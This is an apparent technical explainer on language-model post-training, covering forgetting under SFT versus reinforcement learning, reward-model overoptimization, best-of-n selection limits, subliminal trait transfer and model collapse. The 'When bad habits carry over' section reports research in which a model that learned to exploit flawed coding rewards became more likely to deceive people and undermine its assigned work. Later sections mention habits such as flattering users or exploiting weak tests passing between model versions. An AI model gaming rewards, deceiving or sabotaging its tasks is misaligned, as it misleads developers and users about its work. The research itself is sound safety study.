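Training on one task can also weaken other skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning. They tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the older ones almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but weakened older skills, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

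What best predicted the loss was how far the trained model had drifted from the starting model on the new task's prompts:

drift = Σ π₀(A) · log( π₀(A) / π(A) )

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. The formula sums over the possible answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. A developer can calculate drift during training without data from the older tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Drift explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the parameter changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, drift explained 71%.

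An invented example shows why reinforcement learning tends to drift less. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X in 50% of its attempts and by method Y in 10%, and gets it wrong in the other 40%. If a filter keeps only the correct answers, X makes up 83% of them and Y 17%. A teacher that always uses method Y also gives only correct answers. The distance of each set q from the original model is

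distance = Σ q(A) · log( q(A) / π₀(A) )

This is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, for the model's own correct answers and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for the teacher's. Training on either set would teach the model to solve the problem every time, but the teacher's answers require a shift more than four times as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first result holds generally. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the one produced by rejection sampling from the model is closest to the model. Their proof measures closeness with a second distance, which swaps the roles of the two distributions. In the image experiment, this distance predicted forgetting nearly as well as the first distance, explaining 93% of the variation.

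Further experiments tested whether the algorithm or the source of the text mattered more. Training only on the model's own correct answers, resampled as it improved, preserved older skills about as well as GRPO. Offline training that also used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the closest fully correct set of labels, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

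This suggests that the losses in the 14-billion-parameter experiment came largely from imitating another model. Huan and colleagues also measured drift in that experiment, and on IFEval's prompts it was 0.283 after SFT on direct answers and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained with SFT on long reasoning filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of the reasoning it had learned from mathematics.

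Drift explains only part of the losses on other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across several models, methods and datasets, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Some models that had drifted further forgot less. The paper estimated drift from only 100 examples, which adds noise. It also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and that SFT on text from a model trained with reinforcement learning reduces forgetting.

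Huan and colleagues also measured how far training shifted the models' internal representations, but the size of the shift did not predict how much performance suffered. On non-reasoning tasks, the representations moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after SFT on long reasoning (38.2), although the two models' average scores on those tasks differed by 32 points.

### Do skills compete for space?

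Forgetting may also happen because a model has limited capacity, so a new skill replaces an old one. If so, larger models should forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, but leave open whether capacity is the reason.

The Guru mixture gives some evidence against the idea that domains compete for space in a model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains did as well as or better in each domain than copies trained on that domain alone, whereas competition should have made it do worse. However, the training set had only 18,000 problems, and a far larger one might fill more of a model's capacity.

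Different coding tasks also competed during SFT on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, even though it is a dense model almost 50 times as large as the smaller Guru model. The cause could be contradictory examples more than a lack of capacity. If some answers in the training data explain every line and others give only the code, the model learns two kinds of behaviour, and extra parameters don't help it determine which one a user wants.

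### When bad habits carry over

Harmful behaviour can transfer as well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to exploit flaws in the rewards for coding tasks was also more likely to deceive people and undermine its assigned work in unrelated tests. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in simple conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when the model acted as an agent.

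Anthropic found several remedies. Developers can correct the rewards so that taking the shortcut no longer earns a high reward, or use a wider range of situations in safety training. They can also tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable in that setting. The model may still take the shortcut, but it is then much less likely to misbehave in other situations.

The researchers had deliberately given the model information about such exploits and chosen tasks that allowed them. The study therefore shows that this kind of transfer can happen, but does not estimate how often it happens in normal training. Faulty verifiers are still a greater concern because of this result. If a test accepts a program that only appears to work, training on that program could affect the model's behavior outside coding as well as the quality of its code.

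### How far the results extend to very large models

The largest model in the four transfer studies had 120 billion parameters, and the study that used it trained only small adapters. So the studies' transfer ratios cannot serve as estimates for models such as Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K2. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise say the link between drift and forgetting is unknown for frontier models.

An effect can change direction with model size. DPO raised the MATH scores of the two smaller Tülu 3 models but lowered that of the largest, so testing only the smaller ones would have suggested another gain. A very large model starts from higher scores and has learned more in pre-training, so it may benefit less from training on related tasks and be harmed more by a weaker teacher.

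The broad pattern has better support. In both the 14-billion-parameter model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems improved reasoning far more than it improved conversation. A proof that does not depend on model size also partly supports the advantage of training on a model's own filtered answers over a teacher's. However, the proof covers only how far training moves a model from its starting point, not how much skill the model loses by moving that far.

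Nvidia may already have most of what a proper test would require. It trained more than ten specialist models for the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, at least some of them from the same student model, but it mostly reports each specialist's scores in its own field. Running every benchmark on every specialist would show how each kind of training affected the other categories, and would require no further training.

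## What reward-model filtering lets through

In every category, the answers that a filter wrongly accepts become training data. Stricter selection does not always help, because it also favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Some unwanted traits may not show in the text, so a reward model that reads the text cannot filter them out.

### How far selection moves a model

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and simple mathematics limits how far this can move a model's output. Rank every answer that the model might write by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n answers falls at rank u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

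distance = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n over the selected answers. The result is in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

| Answers drawn | Largest distance (nats) | Highest win rate against one random answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 97% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 99.8% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper limit. It is nearly exact for long texts, where the model rarely writes the same answer twice. But if a question has only two possible answers and the model gives each half the time, the distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer draws. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the win rate cannot exceed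 n/(n + 1) when the reward model decides which answer wins.

Neither limit depends on how good the reward model is. A useless reward model can change the output as much as an excellent one, but only the excellent one reliably improves the answers.

The effect of selection multiplies over repeated rounds. If a model learns to imitate its best-of-8 answers perfectly, and the developer then selects the best of eight again with the same reward model, the result is the same as the best of 64. By the same arithmetic, six rounds of best-of-10 equal the best of a million, or up to 12.8 nats of KL divergence from the original model. Meta retrained Llama 3.1's reward model on new human comparisons before each of its six rounds, so the rounds did not all push towards the same errors.

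### Where true quality starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what strong selection does to true quality. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. As selection became stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve followed

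true gain = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures how much selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly it begins to mislead. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence. They chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

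Suppose a reward model's true gain peaks at 30 answers. According to the formula, eight answers give 91% of the largest possible gain and 64 give 98%, and the gain doesn't fall to zero until about 46,000. If real reward models behave like this, drawing somewhat too many answers does little harm. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d · (α − β · log d), and had to move the policy much further for the same gain.

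Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then favour answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Noise in the scores cannot explain the fall by itself. In the simplest statistical model, if half the variation in scores is noise, half of any increase in score is illusory, but true quality still rises.

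Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size was hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same distance. Nvidia, however, reports that larger policies increasingly exploit smaller reward models, and a comparison of only two small policies cannot show whether this is generally true.

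The experiment also leaves out any flaw in human judgement, because it treats the large reward model's scores as the truth. In real training, people may prefer an answer that only looks good, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly would make the same mistake.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. Among very large models, the clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, whose coding results fell while its helpfulness reward rose.

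### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true quality follows a normal distribution, they prove that

true gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The data can support no further gain once K exceeds log(pM), so the recommended K is about that value.

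They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain closely followed a straight line in √log M. The fit remained good after they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so those results do not establish that the square root is the right form. With either form, returns diminish sharply. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%.

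Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful to developers as a guide to the trend than as a stopping rule. It suggests that buying more labels is a slow way to make strong selection safe.

### Selecting more cautiously

Another approach is to change how the developer selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a reward model whose squared error is ε² on average over the policy's ordinary answers. This average can be small even if the scores of a few rare answers are badly wrong, and best-of-n sampling is more likely to pick such an answer as n grows. They prove that even the best selection method can fall short of a good policy by

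shortfall = ¼ · √( C · ε² )

where C measures how rarely the original policy writes the good policy's answers. Suppose ε² is 0.0025 on a scale where true quality runs from 0 to 1. If one answer in 20 is good, C is 20 and the shortfall can reach 0.06. If one in 100 is good, it can reach 0.125. The same reward model is therefore less reliable on hard prompts, where good answers are rare. Huang and colleagues also designed a selection rule that limits how strongly it favours rare answers, and proved that its results do not get worse as n grows.

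Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise individual answers instead. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, and they subtract this error from the score:

cautious score = reward score − λ · prediction error

Tests of the method used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from Open Assistant. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

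| Test | Reward model alone | With penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the loss on GSM8K, the test whose training problems had been used for the small network. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score worked best. This result reflects the weakness of the reward model as much as the strength of the method, and a better reward model might be usable with less caution.

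A simpler approach is to tune the strength of selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a procedure that looks for the strength just before true quality starts to fall, and reports that it clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-n sampling with little overhead. All these methods choose an answer for immediate use. A developer could also apply them to training data, but the experiments do not show how a model trained on the selected answers would behave.

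### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models on RewardBench, the benchmark Nvidia used, higher scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

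RewardBench 2 tested whether its scores predict how well a reward model selects answers on other benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven such benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, so it accounted for about three quarters of the variation. The correlation was weaker for IFEval. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the scores would be less informative to a developer choosing between two good models.

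Best-of-16 selection closely resembles filtering, so this is good evidence that the benchmark can be used to identify useful filters. However, Malik and colleagues did not train a model on the selected answers.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, where the benchmark predicted results much less well. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top-scoring ones hardly improved the policy at all. Malik and colleagues attribute this to those reward models having started from a different model than the policy or learned from different prompts. They recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Meta and Nvidia followed a similar principle when they built reward models from their own policies.

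### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy writes a good answer A and a poor answer B equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate. The push that training gives to the log-odds of A is

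push = π(A) · π(B) · ( r(A) − r(B) )

where π is the policy's probability and r the reward. This is 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.005 with the second, so the policy initially learns 50 times more slowly from the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers sets a minimum training time. This minimum is proportional to one over the cube root of the variance, so a variance one-thousandth as large makes it ten times longer.

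One experiment compared reward models for training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model's scores as the truth. Compressing those scores without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The exact correlations mean little, because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models and one was deliberately designed to make training slow.

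Reward-model accuracy still matters in longer runs. When the policy trained on an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall.

The finding applies less to filtering. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Ordinary DPO, too, uses only the order within each pair once the developer has labelled it. Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimization also uses the size of the score gap, so the policy would learn almost nothing from a gap of 0.02. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would undo a uniform compression of the scores, but it would also magnify noise in scores that lie close together.

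The variance of the reward scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, and in the experiments the best reward model changed from policy to policy. Before training, a developer can check this with little compute by scoring a few thousand of the policy's own answers and measuring how much the scores vary for each prompt.

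### A trait with no visible trace

Even an accurate reward model with well-separated scores can evaluate only what is in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to the trait. They instructed a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The filtered sequences contained no mention of cats, but students trained on them sometimes showed a fondness for cats, mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

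According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another group found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

A reward-model filter cannot remove a trait that is undetectable in any single example. If a teacher model writes the digit 7 in 11% of places instead of 10%, a sequence of ten digits has 1.1 sevens on average instead of 1.0, and no reward model could identify the teacher from one sequence. Over 10,000 digits the difference is about 100 sevens, more than three standard deviations, but finding it requires knowing what to count. The real patterns are probably spread over many features at once. Because a reward model scores the quality of one answer at a time, it lets these answers through as good ones.

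The role of the base model follows from a simplified calculation. Let the student start with parameters θ, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change δ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's parameters move in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

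δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Training on numbers can therefore also move the student towards the part of δ that produces the love of cats. If the student has a different base model, its parameters have different functions and the argument no longer applies.

Developers of very large models often train a model on the output of another that shares its base. Meta trained each version of Llama 3.1 405B partly on answers by earlier versions, and DeepSeek built R1's first training examples from the output of R1-Zero, which has the same base model. If an earlier version had an undesirable habit, such as flattering users or exploiting weak tests, filtering its answers for quality might not keep the habit out of the next version. The conversation data for Nemotron 3 Ultra came from GLM-5, which has a different base, so this kind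 of transfer should be much weaker there. The experiments on forgetting showed that training a model on its own answers helps preserve its older skills, and it may preserve unwanted traits for the same reason.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. If that is correct, developers who update all of a model's parameters have less to worry about. But the paper studies open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and the effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not published the sizes of those models either, so the evidence does not show whether the effect occurs in models above 300 billion parameters. Until that is known, testing the trained model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data is safer than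 inspecting the data, which may reveal nothing.

### Training on synthetic data again and again

Small losses can also build up over several generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) warned of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models deteriorate. Rare material tends to disappear first. If one answer in 1,000 uses an unusual method, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a model trained on that sample may stop using the method, leaving the next generation even fewer examples to learn from.

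*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by Feng and colleagues, argues that selection can prevent this, and that the selector does not have to be perfect. A small invented model shows how. A model solves 60% of its problems, and each new generation learns from the previous one's answers but gets a tenth of the correct solutions wrong through imperfect copying. If a filter keeps correct answers r times as often as wrong ones, the share of correct answers p changes to

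new p = 0.9 · r · p / ( r · p + 1 − p )

| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | After 5 generations | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no filter) | 35% | 21% | 0% |
| 90% | 75% | 52% | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| 90% | 20% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The model loses the skill without a filter, but even a filter that lets through 60% of the wrong answers is enough to improve it. To maintain the model's original 60% accuracy, the filter only has to keep correct answers a third more often than wrong ones.

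The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to detect. Suppose each generation turns 1% of its sound answers into a kind of error that the filter always misses, such as a false but plausible historical claim. After ten generations, nearly 10% of the answers contain this error, however well the filter removes others. Over many generations, the kinds of error a reward model consistently misses can therefore matter more than its average accuracy.

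The large models described so far do not show collapse, although Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 both went through several rounds of training on largely synthetic data. Neither is a strict test, because both also used a huge amount of mostly human pre-training text and many human-written prompts. Collapse is a greater danger when synthetic text replaces these sources than when developers add it to them.

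### How selection narrows variety

Selection can reduce variety even when it prevents a loss of quality. Suppose a model explains things equally well as a story or a list and uses each style half the time, but the reward model always scores lists slightly higher. Best-of-8 sampling keeps a story only if all eight answers are stories, which happens on average once in 256 prompts. After one round of training on the selected answers, the model would write almost nothing but lists.

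This is hard to detect from the KL divergence. The model started with only two styles, so the divergence here is just 0.67 nats, well below the 1.2 nats that best-of-8 sampling can reach. Measuring average quality doesn't help either, since the lists are as good as the stories.

A reward model causes less of this damage if it gives equally good answers similar scores. RewardBench 2 tests for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers. The leading models scored from about 67 to 91 on this test. The model with the best overall score, 84.1, scored 81.2 here, lower than several models that ranked below it overall.

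What gets through also depends on how the developer uses the scores. A threshold would keep both the stories and the lists if both scored above it, and so would a verifier that checks only whether the content is correct. A developer can also keep several different answers to each prompt instead of only the best one. Adding answers from earlier versions of the model, as Meta did when Llama 2 became worse at rhyming, may restore some of what selection has removed.

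Protecting variety can conflict with preventing over-optimization. A penalty on unusual answers, like the one Yu and colleagues tested, lowers the scores of overrated answers, but it also lowers the scores of correct solutions that use methods the model rarely tries. On hard problems, where an overly strict filter already removes many good examples, those rare solutions may be the ones the model most needs to learn.
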